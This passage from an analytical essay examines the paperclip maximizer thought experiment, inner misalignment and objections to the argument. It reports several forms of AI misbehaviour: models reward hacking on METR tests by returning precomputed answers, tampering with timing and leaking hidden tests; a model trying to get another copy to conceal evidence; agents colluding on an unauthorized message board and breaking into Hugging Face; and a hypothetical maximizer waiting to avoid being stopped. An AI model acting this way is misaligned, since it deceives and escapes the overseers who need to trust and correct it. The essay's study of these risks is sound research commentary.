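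The numbers are enormous. Suppose a machine can use all 6 × 10²⁷ grams of the Earth, and compare an ordinary one-gram paperclip with a paperclip-shaped molecule of 10,000 carbon atoms, which would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams:

- ordinary paperclips: 6 × 10²⁷
- molecular paperclips: about 3 × 10⁴⁶

Tiny paperclips score about five billion billion times as much, but only if the goal counts objects. If it counted grams of paperclip, size would make no difference, and if it set a minimum size, the machine would stop shrinking the paperclips at that size. Training might produce any of these goals.

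Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a different argument in July 2024, in a post called *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*, which appears in the list under the AI Alignment Forum's entry. He presented it as the version of Yudkowsky's argument he wished he had known a few years earlier, and was careful not to say that he endorsed it or that Yudkowsky would. It has two premises:

1. As AIs become more intelligent, they represent the world in a more compressed way.
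2. The simplest goals resemble squiggle-maximization, meaning filling the universe with copies of some small pattern.

If compression applies to an AI's goals as well as its beliefs, then its goals should drift towards squiggles as it becomes more intelligent.

The second premise is easier to see with a little algebra. Divide the universe into N equal regions, and suppose that the machine scores each one by the same rule and adds up the results:

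U = u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(x_N)

Here *x₁* is whatever the machine puts in the first region, and so on. If one arrangement scores highest, the machine does best by finding it and repeating it N times. The rule is short because it doesn't include how the regions relate to one another. Human values don't seem to work like that. A thousand copies of one novel are worth less than a thousand different novels, and a rule that captured this would have to compare the regions.

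Readers mostly attacked the first premise. One pointed out that a dog is smarter than a paramecium and has more complicated goals, and that people's goals are more complicated still. A more intelligent mind may need less space for each idea, but it also has ideas that a simpler mind can't have. Another reader objected that good compression preserves what it compresses. A machine with a better theory of psychology may be able to describe human happiness more briefly, but it would still be describing happiness.

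Ngo replied that there may be no clean line between goals and beliefs, since wanting something is often much like deeply believing that it would be good. He noticed that his own mind tries to simplify his moral goals in roughly the way it simplifies his beliefs. His critic answered that growing wiser had made his own values more complicated. We can't infer much about a superintelligence from either man's experience, but the comparison between animals is a real problem for the argument. As it stands, the argument gives a reason to think training could produce squiggles, but not much reason to expect that it will.

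Yudkowsky himself isn't confident that a superintelligence would want tiny squiggles. When someone asked how likely it was that an uncontrolled one would mainly want them, he said perhaps one in four, but added that he had never thought about the question before that day and could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if such a machine ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones, which is nearly the opposite of Ngo's conclusion.

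He can be this relaxed because he thinks nothing else depends on it. The objects could be mechanical clocks, or squiggles of nickel as big as a solar system. His argument requires that they be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay on how to treat agents with different values, allows for a still messier result, in which the machine pursues a "kludge" of stand-ins that training happened to leave and never fills the universe with any one pattern.

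### What if the machine learns a hundred goals?

Yudkowsky rejects the hope that a machine with many goals might include human well-being among them. He says that a machine with one goal is only easier to explain, and that a machine with a hundred would do the same to us, because the chance that any of the hundred involves happy people who care about one another is practically zero. He says this is also true of models that learn from human writing. Learning from it might make good values much more likely than they would otherwise be, but still extremely unlikely.

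How much the extra goals help depends on the chance that each one is good. If the chances are independent and each is *p*, the chance that at least one of a hundred is good is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

| Chance that any one goal is good | Chance that at least one of 100 is |
|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.01% |
| one in a thousand | 10% |
| one in a hundred | 63% |

Yudkowsky is right if the top row is realistic. If the bottom row is realistic, the number of goals matters a great deal, although a good goal would still need enough weight to win people a share of the resources. We can't tell from CoinRun or the argument about squiggles which row to use. The wrong goals in the experiments were closely related to the right ones, which is some reason to doubt the top row, but those agents were weak and the games were simple.

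His pessimism about this is the basis for the title of the book he and Nate Soares published in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a claim about nearly every goal that training might produce, so it requires something like the top row to be true, but it doesn't require the goal to be tiny paperclips.

### Does the 2003 record support him?

Yudkowsky says his original example was never about somebody ordering paperclips, which fits his March 2003 message well. He also says it was about people losing control of a goal while building the machine, but that isn't in the message.

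His other early messages don't help much. His February 2004 defence of the example assumed a machine with a separate part for scoring outcomes, which makes it less likely that he was thinking of anything like modern training. But that doesn't refute him, because people could also lose control of a goal in a machine of that design, and he may have explained how in the message nobody can find.

The term "inner misalignment" certainly came later than the first paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the underlying worry back to at least 2016, with Yudkowsky among the first they cite. Yudkowsky was therefore making the argument well before the dispute over the name, but in the surviving record it appears about thirteen years after the first paperclips, which he now says stood for it.

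Some critics find the delay suspicious. One asked why someone trying to save the world, with a popular blog, would let almost everyone misunderstand his best-known example for a decade and then correct them in an unclear tweet. The complaint somewhat overstates the delay, since he had corrected the factory version in Wired in 2017, five years before the tweet exchange. But Bostrom's factory version had already been in print for three years by 2017, and people who learned the story from Bostrom did not misunderstand it.

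Yudkowsky has also put his original meaning in a weaker form, saying that if we hand the future to just any superintelligence, the best outcome by its standards may be almost worthless by ours. This is the arbitrary-goal reading, and it doesn't involve training or a machine's failure to learn what people were trying to teach it. The 2003 message supports this reading better than the others.

### The dispute over "squiggle maximizer"

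By April 2023, editors had renamed the reference entry shared by LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')". A historical note in the entry explains that many people thought the AI had been instructed to make paperclips and took the lesson to be outer misalignment. The note originally stated as fact that the intended lesson was inner misalignment. An editor later changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this, which describes the evidence more accurately.

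Critics of the change say that these are two ideas and that the new name erases one of them. They argue that a machine that makes literal paperclips because somebody asked for them isn't a squiggle maximizer. Even if both ideas grew out of one message, they say, the origin of a phrase doesn't determine what it means now. One critic was particularly annoyed that the editors had applied the new label to old posts that were about paperclips.

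The text of the entry partly supports the critics. An older version said that the machine might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them. That sentence, which doesn't fit molecular squiggles because nobody can buy them, is no longer there. Elsewhere the entry still refers to paperclips, and it concludes that for an AI to be dependably safe, its makers would have to program it with human values, or with the ability and the goal of working them out. That advice was natural when people imagined writing a machine's goals by hand, but it is odd in an entry renamed to warn that a machine may end up with a different goal from the one people gave it.

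The best defence of the renaming is that the usual story leads people to look for the fault in the request, when it may lie in the AI's training. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* imagines a man called John who asks a superintelligent AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. In the usual telling, she takes him literally and destroys the world, like an evil genie, so John's mistake was careless wording. But John might ask for ten paperclips, or a holiday in Bali, and Mary might make mountains of paperclips anyway because some quirk of her training left her liking them, which no change to his request would prevent. The post compares the two failures to a message going wrong when the sender writes it or when the receiver reads it.

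That is a good reason to give the second idea its own name, but not to take the name away from the first. "Squiggle" was also an awkward choice, because it describes the shape of the object rather than the origin of the goal. Someone could tell a machine to make squiggles, and training could produce a machine whose goal is to make ordinary paperclips, even though nobody chose that goal. One reader of the entry asked whether every superintelligence with inner misalignment is a squiggle maximizer or only some of them. By Yudkowsky's own rough odds, it would be about a quarter.

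Yudkowsky's short reference entry on LessWrong, last updated in October 2025, still uses the old name, "Paperclip maximizer", though it links to the renamed entry.

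## The objection that a superintelligent machine would not be so stupid

People who disagree about where the machine's goal came from can still doubt the whole story for the same reason. They think a machine able to outwit humanity would surely know that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips, so it would have to be both brilliant and stupid to go ahead anyway.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from the book, he calls the paperclip scenario and others like it "self-refuting". He says they assume that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains would wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker compares such an AI to the robot in the television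 comedy *Get Smart*, which hears "Grab the waiter" and lifts the man over its head. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and choosing well between conflicting goals, so engineers could not forget to install these abilities in an otherwise brilliant machine.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker repeats the argument almost word for word and adds that people with such fears overlook the norms and institutions societies use to control technology. In another piece, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system pursuing only paperclips would be "artificially stupid" and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge.

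Richard Loosemore makes a more technical case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), arguing that such doomsday machines are logically incoherent. The nanny of the title is an AI that aims to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), traces the example to a New Yorker article by Gary Marcus. In an essay version on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Loosemore also criticizes two other scenarios. He calls them the Gobbling Psychopath, which he credits to Omohundro, and the Smiley Tiling Berserker.

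Loosemore objects that the nanny's plan contradicts what the machine knows about people, who are begging it to stop. A machine that ignored such a glaring contradiction would presumably ignore others. He expects that it would have made similar mistakes throughout its development and been too stupid to become superintelligent. In a 2015 version for LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicts that the machine would notice the incoherence in its own design and modify itself, probably becoming safer. The post has a score of −5 and 349 comments.

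### The two premises

The objection needs two premises:

1. A machine able to defeat humanity would understand what its makers meant.
2. A machine that understood what its makers meant would do it.

Most people who worry about the paperclip maximizer accept that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers want. The machine in the story deceives its makers, which it could hardly do without that understanding. A maximizer that misunderstood people would be easier to stop.

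Suppose a machine can start converting the planet openly, or wait until nobody can interfere. If nobody interfered, starting now would produce 10 billion paperclips and waiting would produce 9 billion, because of the lost time. But people would stop the machine 90% of the time if it started openly and 10% of the time if it waited.

| What the machine believes | Expected paperclips if it starts openly | Expected paperclips if it waits |
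|---|---|---|
| Nobody will object | 10 billion | 9 billion |
| People will object, with the odds above | 1 billion | 8.1 billion |

A machine that misunderstands people starts making paperclips openly, and they will probably switch it off, so a machine that understands them waits. Understanding what people want changes the machine's plan but not its goal, which in both cases is to maximize the number of paperclips.

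So the objection depends on the second premise, which Pinker himself gives a reason to doubt. Earlier in the same extract, he argues against the idea that clever machines would want to dominate us. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart "is not the same as wanting something." His example is the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. This argument is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't make a machine want power, it is hard to see why it would make a machine want to do what its makers meant.

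Pinker can answer that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals, but a machine can only balance the goals it has. In another of his examples, an AI with the goal of keeping the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. Flooding the town is a blunder if protecting it is also one of the machine's goals, but if its only goal is to maintain the water level, it has no conflict to resolve. Pinker's argument then rests on the claim that sensible people would never build such a machine and give it power. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineers and their employers, and it doesn't follow from what intelligence is.

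### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, gave what became the usual reply in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. The essay predates Loosemore's paper, but it quotes and answers an earlier statement of his view. It opens with a parody in which someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. They conclude that the disaster is impossible, because the genie can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody made it hate them. They have overlooked the possibility that the genie understood the wish and didn't care what they meant.

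Bensinger thinks the natural response, programming the machine to make paperclips *in the way that I mean*, gets the order of events wrong. Developers have to give a goal to an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed, and the seed may not be clever enough to understand "what I mean". They have to describe the idea in terms it can use, and their description may be slightly off. When the machine later becomes superintelligent, it will see the error and understand what they intended, but, like Bostrom's maximizer, it will protect the goal it has instead of correcting it. Bensinger says that finding a way to make the seed care about its makers' real intentions would itself solve the safety problem.

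He also gives a reason why a machine might become very capable without acquiring good goals on the way, which bears on Loosemore's point about development. In the passage Bensinger quotes, Loosemore had said that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also fail to realize that a huge current would fry its own circuits. But a machine that is wrong about electricity can learn from its failed predictions, if it survives, whereas a machine with the wrong goal can go on predicting everything correctly, so somebody has to notice and correct the goal.

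Loosemore's argument still has some force when the machine uses the same learned concepts for choosing as for predicting. Suppose it aims at happiness as it has learned the concept from people. If that concept is so poor that it includes being drugged against one's will, the machine will also predict people's behavior badly, and its developers may notice long before it becomes powerful. Sotala wrote that after long discussions he finally understood Loosemore's point and thought it important. But somebody would still have to connect the machine's goal to an accurate concept of happiness rather than to a cruder score.

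Loosemore thinks his opponents imagine a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong post, denies this on Yudkowsky's behalf. According to the post, Yudkowsky expects the machine to learn from the protests that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. The protests would still have no effect, because nobody programmed the machine to want what its programmers want. A machine can accept that it could be wrong about any fact and still never question its goal, because a goal isn't a claim that evidence could refute.

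Russell's proposed machine is an exception because it is uncertain about its true objective. It would treat screaming patients as strong evidence against the drip and would stop. Loosemore's prediction is about right for such a machine, but the machine would stop because of its particular design, not just because it was clever.

### Which readings the objection damages

The objection is strongest against the popular version of the bad-instruction reading. If a boss types "make as many paperclips as you can" and a superintelligence destroys the world because it took the words literally, it has failed at something most children can do. Pinker is right to find that silly. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* accuses him of attacking "a small village of straw men", but he did not invent this one; the Italian article that summed up the paperclip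 story as a misunderstanding appeared eight years after his book.

The objection does not rule out other versions of the bad-instruction reading. A much more intelligent version of the CoastRunners agent, with the game's score as its goal, might still go round in circles even if it knew that its makers wanted it to win the race.

The objection has almost no force against the arbitrary-goal reading, since the machine did not get its goal by interpreting what anyone wanted. The AI Alignment Forum's entry says that turning everything into paperclips "may seem more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence", but that it would be stupid only for a being with human values. A critic could still claim that a clever enough mind would discover that paperclips are not worth having, but that is the separate objection from morality.

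The learned-goal reading also doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding its makers. The machine understands what they were trying to teach it but pursues a different goal. Pinker's point about testing is more relevant here, because developers who tested a system thoroughly might notice its strange goal. But as with the coin in CoinRun, they would need a test in which the wrong goal and the right one led to different behavior.

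### What language models changed

For years this was mostly an argument about imaginary machines, until language models arrived that could discuss ethics sensibly and usually did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett cited OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should now consider the problem easier than they once did.

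Barnett's claim is easy to confuse with Pinker's. Barnett separates understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them, and he opens the post by warning that he is not saying MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them. A machine that understands our values might lie about them or keep quiet, so specifying them requires a function that people can consult openly, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a rating of how good it is. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing one that is about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He agrees that making a machine care about those ratings is a further problem, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares.

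Barnett has good evidence that MIRI once thought specifying values was hard too. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's broom flooding the room in *Fantasia* as "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first problem he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Language models now understand English sentences very well, so the remark looks badly wrong. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to understand language this well so early.

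MIRI's side answers that the difficulty was always in making a system care about what humans value. Soares recalls people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". The older texts only partly support this account.

Barnett draws on Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until it gets the outcome you specified. It doesn't accept English, so you select your mother from a photograph and enter a function that rewards distance between her and the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding exceptions, but Yudkowsky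 concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim about what a superintelligence couldn't understand. He is right, because the pump has no mind and so can't misunderstand anything. He also says in the preface that the example isn't literally about AI and that the essay's point is how complex human values are, which matters for the goals an AI would need to have. One reviewer of Barnett's post called it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI, but Yudkowsky denies only that the example is literally about AI.

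But the essay supports Barnett on specification. The pump has no goal of its own and pursues exactly the function its owner enters, so the disaster comes entirely from what she left out. If she could have entered the judgment of something like GPT-4 instead of a distance, her mother would have been much more likely to survive. The essay says that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, but it doesn't treat making the genie care as a separate problem. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, separates the two more clearly. It uses the comparison with evolution to argue that developers must make a system pursue the intended goal, not just work out what it is. It also calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine implausible if not impossible. MIRI therefore thought that both problems were hard, and specification now looks a good deal easier.

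How much easier depends on how the machine uses the function. Suppose a language model rates plans well, except that it gives its top score to one terrible plan in every 10,000 plans and never to a good one. Someone who asks it about ten plans has roughly a 0.1% chance of meeting an error. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about a hundred errors and choose one of them. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says the early essays set no such standard. He can point to a passage in which Yudkowsky describes the target as the judgements *you* would make. But Yudkowsky also warned in 2007 that a more intelligent genie would find plans that neither he nor his readers would think of, so the worry about a powerful search was already present then.

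Barnett has since said that he worded the post carelessly, and has restated his main point using the paperclip example. He recalls a common scenario in which an AI is told in English to make as many paperclips as it can and follows the instruction too literally. Today's language models, he says, usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This is good evidence against that popular scenario, but a machine that had learned some other goal might also follow instructions for as long as doing so served that goal.

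### Models that cheat and can say so

Understanding what people want does not seem to be enough to make a model comply. METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, has evidence that some models take shortcuts they know are unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, but it wrote one that found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. When METR's researchers asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

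METR counted cheating in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task. On HCAST, a broader collection, it found 8 cases in 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggests that the difference may arise partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks. Barnett's "usually" therefore holds on HCAST, but it is much less reassuring where a model can see how to get a high score without doing the work.

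The researchers also tried asking o3 not to cheat. They took the task on which it had always cheated and ran each version of the prompt 20 times, counting how often its first response described a plan to cheat:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| please do not cheat | 80% |
| please do not reward hack | 70% |
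| scientists will use the result in research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so the table can't show that any wording helped. Most of the cheating continued despite plain requests. METR contrasts this with CoastRunners, where the agent had no general knowledge and couldn't have known it was exploiting a mistake.

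There are some reasons for caution. On some tasks o3 reliably said that its actions did match the user's intentions, and METR acknowledges that models may treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is fair. METR also counted runs in which o3 tried to read leaked answers that did not exist, which is a strange kind of cheating. An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove what the model had represented when it acted. However, OpenAI gave METR some of the reasoning o3 had written while working, and the flagged samples contained much the same thoughts about cheating as its visible output.

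These results refute the second premise as a general rule, because they show that a system can recognize that people don't want something and do it anyway. They also complicate Pinker's point about testing. METR found the cheating in tests before OpenAI released o3, and saw similar results in the released version. The cheating was fairly harmless and easy to spot, so releasing the model was nothing like giving it control of the universe, but finding a fault in testing doesn't ensure that developers will fix it before release.

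A year later the problem had grown large enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how the researchers scored the cheating:

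- as failure: about 11.3 hours
- left out of the data: about 71 hours
- as success: more than 270 hours

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The uncertainty range for the middle figure alone is 13 to 11,400 hours. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The cheating rate may depend partly on the prompts, and METR was measuring ability rather than alignment. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. Still, if better understanding led to better compliance, one would expect a newer and more capable model to cheat less, and this one did not.

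None of this reveals a final goal. GPT-5.6 Sol might want high scores for their own sake, which would make it a little like a paperclip maximizer. Or it might have learned to exploit loopholes because that earned reward in training, and now do so out of habit whenever a task looks similar. METR leans towards the second explanation for o3, pointing out that the model receives no reward for its score in these tests. o3 also described its tricks in comments in the code it submitted, which fits a habit better than a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol is less reassuring, because the incidents OpenAI reported to METR include attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior. To tell a habit from a final goal, researchers would need to know whether a model pursues high scores across very different situations and gives up other things to get them.

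## Whether present AI systems resemble the maximizer

A system that cheats on a test resembles the paperclip maximizer in one way, since it puts a number ahead of what people wanted from it. But the machine in the story also has exactly one goal, never gives up on it, and gathers power and resources to achieve it. A real system could have one of these features without the others. A salesman may chase every order relentlessly and forget about sales at the weekend, while someone with a single overriding passion may be too disorganized to get anywhere with it. So it helps to ask three questions about present systems:

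- Does the system have one goal?
- Does it pursue its goals persistently, over a long time and in spite of obstacles?
- Does it seek the same means, such as information, access and computing power, whatever its task?

A common view is that the answers are mostly no, because the example describes an older kind of AI.

### One score or many kinds of training

The CoastRunners boat is the older kind of system, because it learned everything by trial and error on one explicit score. One can easily imagine a vastly more capable version covering the planet in lagoons to raise that score.

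A language model starts by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. By the time developers reward it for anything, it can already imitate many kinds of writer and has learned a good deal about what people want. Developers then train it on feedback from people who compare its answers, other models that rate them, and programs that check whether its code works. No single number covers all this feedback, and none of it measures the state of the world the way a paperclip count does.

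But the contrast is easy to overstate. Training a system on a score does not necessarily make it pursue that score, as CoinRun showed. The machine in the story is closer to a chess program, which contains a rule for rating positions and searches for moves that lead to highly rated ones. Yudkowsky assumed such a design when he defended the example in 2004. So the example may describe an older idea of how people would build AI more than the learning systems they built.

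Language models have also become more like the boat in one respect. Developers now train them by trial and error on long tasks that are scored automatically, and METR found models cheating on very similar tasks.

### Personas and slow adoption

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says his company's researchers have found that models are much messier than this and inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they first learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone. A model that learned to run a paperclip factory by imitating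 conscientious managers would have learned to buy wire and might never consider stealing it.

One of Amodei's examples is hard to reconcile with a machine that only maximizes its score. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude in environments where cheating was possible and told it not to cheat. It cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei interprets this as the model concluding that it was a bad person. The wider bad behavior stopped when the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating. Cheating presumably earned the same score under both sets of instructions, so a pure score-maximizer would have had no reason to behave differently.

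*On The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes a dispute over whether the original essay attacks a straw man. To some extent it does, since Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the machine to have a single goal. But his argument does need good goals to be extremely unlikely, which is much harder to believe if models inherit their motivations from human writing.

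Amodei still thinks that models will go on developing strange behaviors for many different reasons, and that some of these behaviors will be focused, persistent and destructive. A model might pick up the role of a rebellious machine from science fiction, much like the program in Gwern's story that read about Clippy and began to play the part. It might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else, or seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power is useful. Amodei says that dropping the simple story should make people less worried about the disaster it describes and more worried about ones they haven't foreseen.

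The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the story for reasons largely unrelated to how AI systems work internally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organizations change slowly and are especially slow to trust new methods where mistakes are dangerous.

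Their example of the need for caution is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its makers tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it less useful as an early warning. The same argument implies that the paperclip machine would have to work reliably on many small jobs before anyone gave it access to the world's steel supply, and that people would discover its faults in the process.

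This is a good argument against the version in which a factory owner switches on an untested superintelligence. It doesn't answer any of the three questions, because a machine can be persistent and single-minded whether or not anyone gives it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. Their view therefore depends heavily on systems being unable to do serious harm before anyone deploys them.

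### Measuring the hot mess

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions tried to measure how far models' failures resemble steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They started from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 suggestion that as things become more intelligent, a single goal explains less and less of their behavior.

The researchers give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of the individual answers around that average:

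error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that answers B every time has an incoherence of 0, because it always makes the same mistake. A model that varies its answers among B, C and D has a high incoherence. The idea is that a machine pursuing the wrong goal would err consistently, whereas a hot mess would make many different mistakes.

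They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model family. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They wanted to see whether a network that learns to be an optimizer first gets the goal right or first gets good at pursuing it.

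The clearest result was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions often involve longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, even though their average accuracy was about the same. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about disconnection, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have a settled preference about it.

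Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were less scattered than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as scattered or more so on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the optimizer experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that a network learns the right objective faster than it learns to act on it coherently over many steps.

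They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often look like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the systems that move from one state to another by fixed rules, only a vanishingly small fraction optimize a fixed quantity. This has the same weakness as arguments from randomly drawn goals, because developers put a lot of effort into building systems that complete tasks. People can easily build calculators, even though systems that add correctly are also a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems.

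### What the measure can't distinguish

The measure has a peculiarity that is easiest to see on the programming tasks. The researchers recorded a 1 for each automatic test that a model's code passed and a 0 for each one it failed. If a model passes a certain test in a fraction *p* of its runs, the quantities are:

- error: 1 − p
- bias²: (1 − p)²
- variance: p(1 − p)
- variance as a share of error: p

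For a single test, then, incoherence is simply the pass rate. Some invented records show what this does over a set of tests:

| Record on the tests | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| always passes the same half and fails the other half | 0.5 | 0% |
| passes every test in half of its runs | 0.5 | 50% |
| passes every test in 90% of its runs | 0.1 | 90% |

The last model is easily the best programmer of the three and also the most incoherent. Hägele and colleagues say that a model can make fewer errors and still become more incoherent, because they measure incoherence as a share of total error. But a reader who hears that larger models are sometimes "more incoherent" may picture an increasingly erratic system, when it could be one that rarely fails. In the optimizer experiment, for instance, the larger networks got closer to the lowest point than the smaller ones.

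The first model in the table shows another limitation. It fails the same tests every time, so all its error counts as bias, but it may just not know how to pass them. Consistent failure therefore isn't evidence of a goal. High variance doesn't rule out a goal either, because an agent determined to cheat might try a different trick in every run and break different tests each time.

None of this explains away the finding about length, because the long and short attempts had similar average scores. It isn't clear that length causes the incoherence, though, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

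The researchers divide bias into two gaps, one between a system's behavior and its training objective, and one between that objective and what people intended. These correspond closely to inner and outer misalignment. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, because the answers counted as correct really were correct. They acknowledge this limitation, which is the most important one. They worry that when the objective is poor, this gap would become the largest source of error as models became more capable and other errors shrank. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about a superintelligent version of the CoastRunners boat, and the researchers recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

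### Overshooting a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) looks for behavior closer to the paperclip maximizer's. It tests whether the danger of unbounded maximization, usually illustrated with older learning systems, also applies to language models. The tests draw on biology and economics, where more is not always better. A body needs enough water but not too much, and a person with plenty of bread would rather have some cheese. The model is given a simplified version of the situation and has to keep such quantities in balance over many steps.

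Models sometimes managed this for a while, but then kept increasing something they were supposed to hold steady, or pursued one objective and neglected the others. The paper's title calls these failures "notable", and a LessWrong post about the same research, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, calls them "systematic". If different runs go wrong in the same direction, the error would count as bias. Long tasks therefore don't always produce the scatter that Hägele and colleagues found.

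Calling these models maximizers would be a stretch. A paperclip maximizer would overproduce from the start unless it had a reason to wait, whereas these models began by doing what was asked. A language model also tends to continue patterns in its text, so one that has written "increase" 20 times may write it again for that reason alone. The tests show that a system can act as if it had an unlimited goal without planning to achieve one. Such behavior could still do damage if the system controlled something important.

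### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three people from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed evidence so far of real AI systems pursuing a target for days against their developer's wishes.

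The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared system. Roughly 1,200 agents used this unauthorized message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

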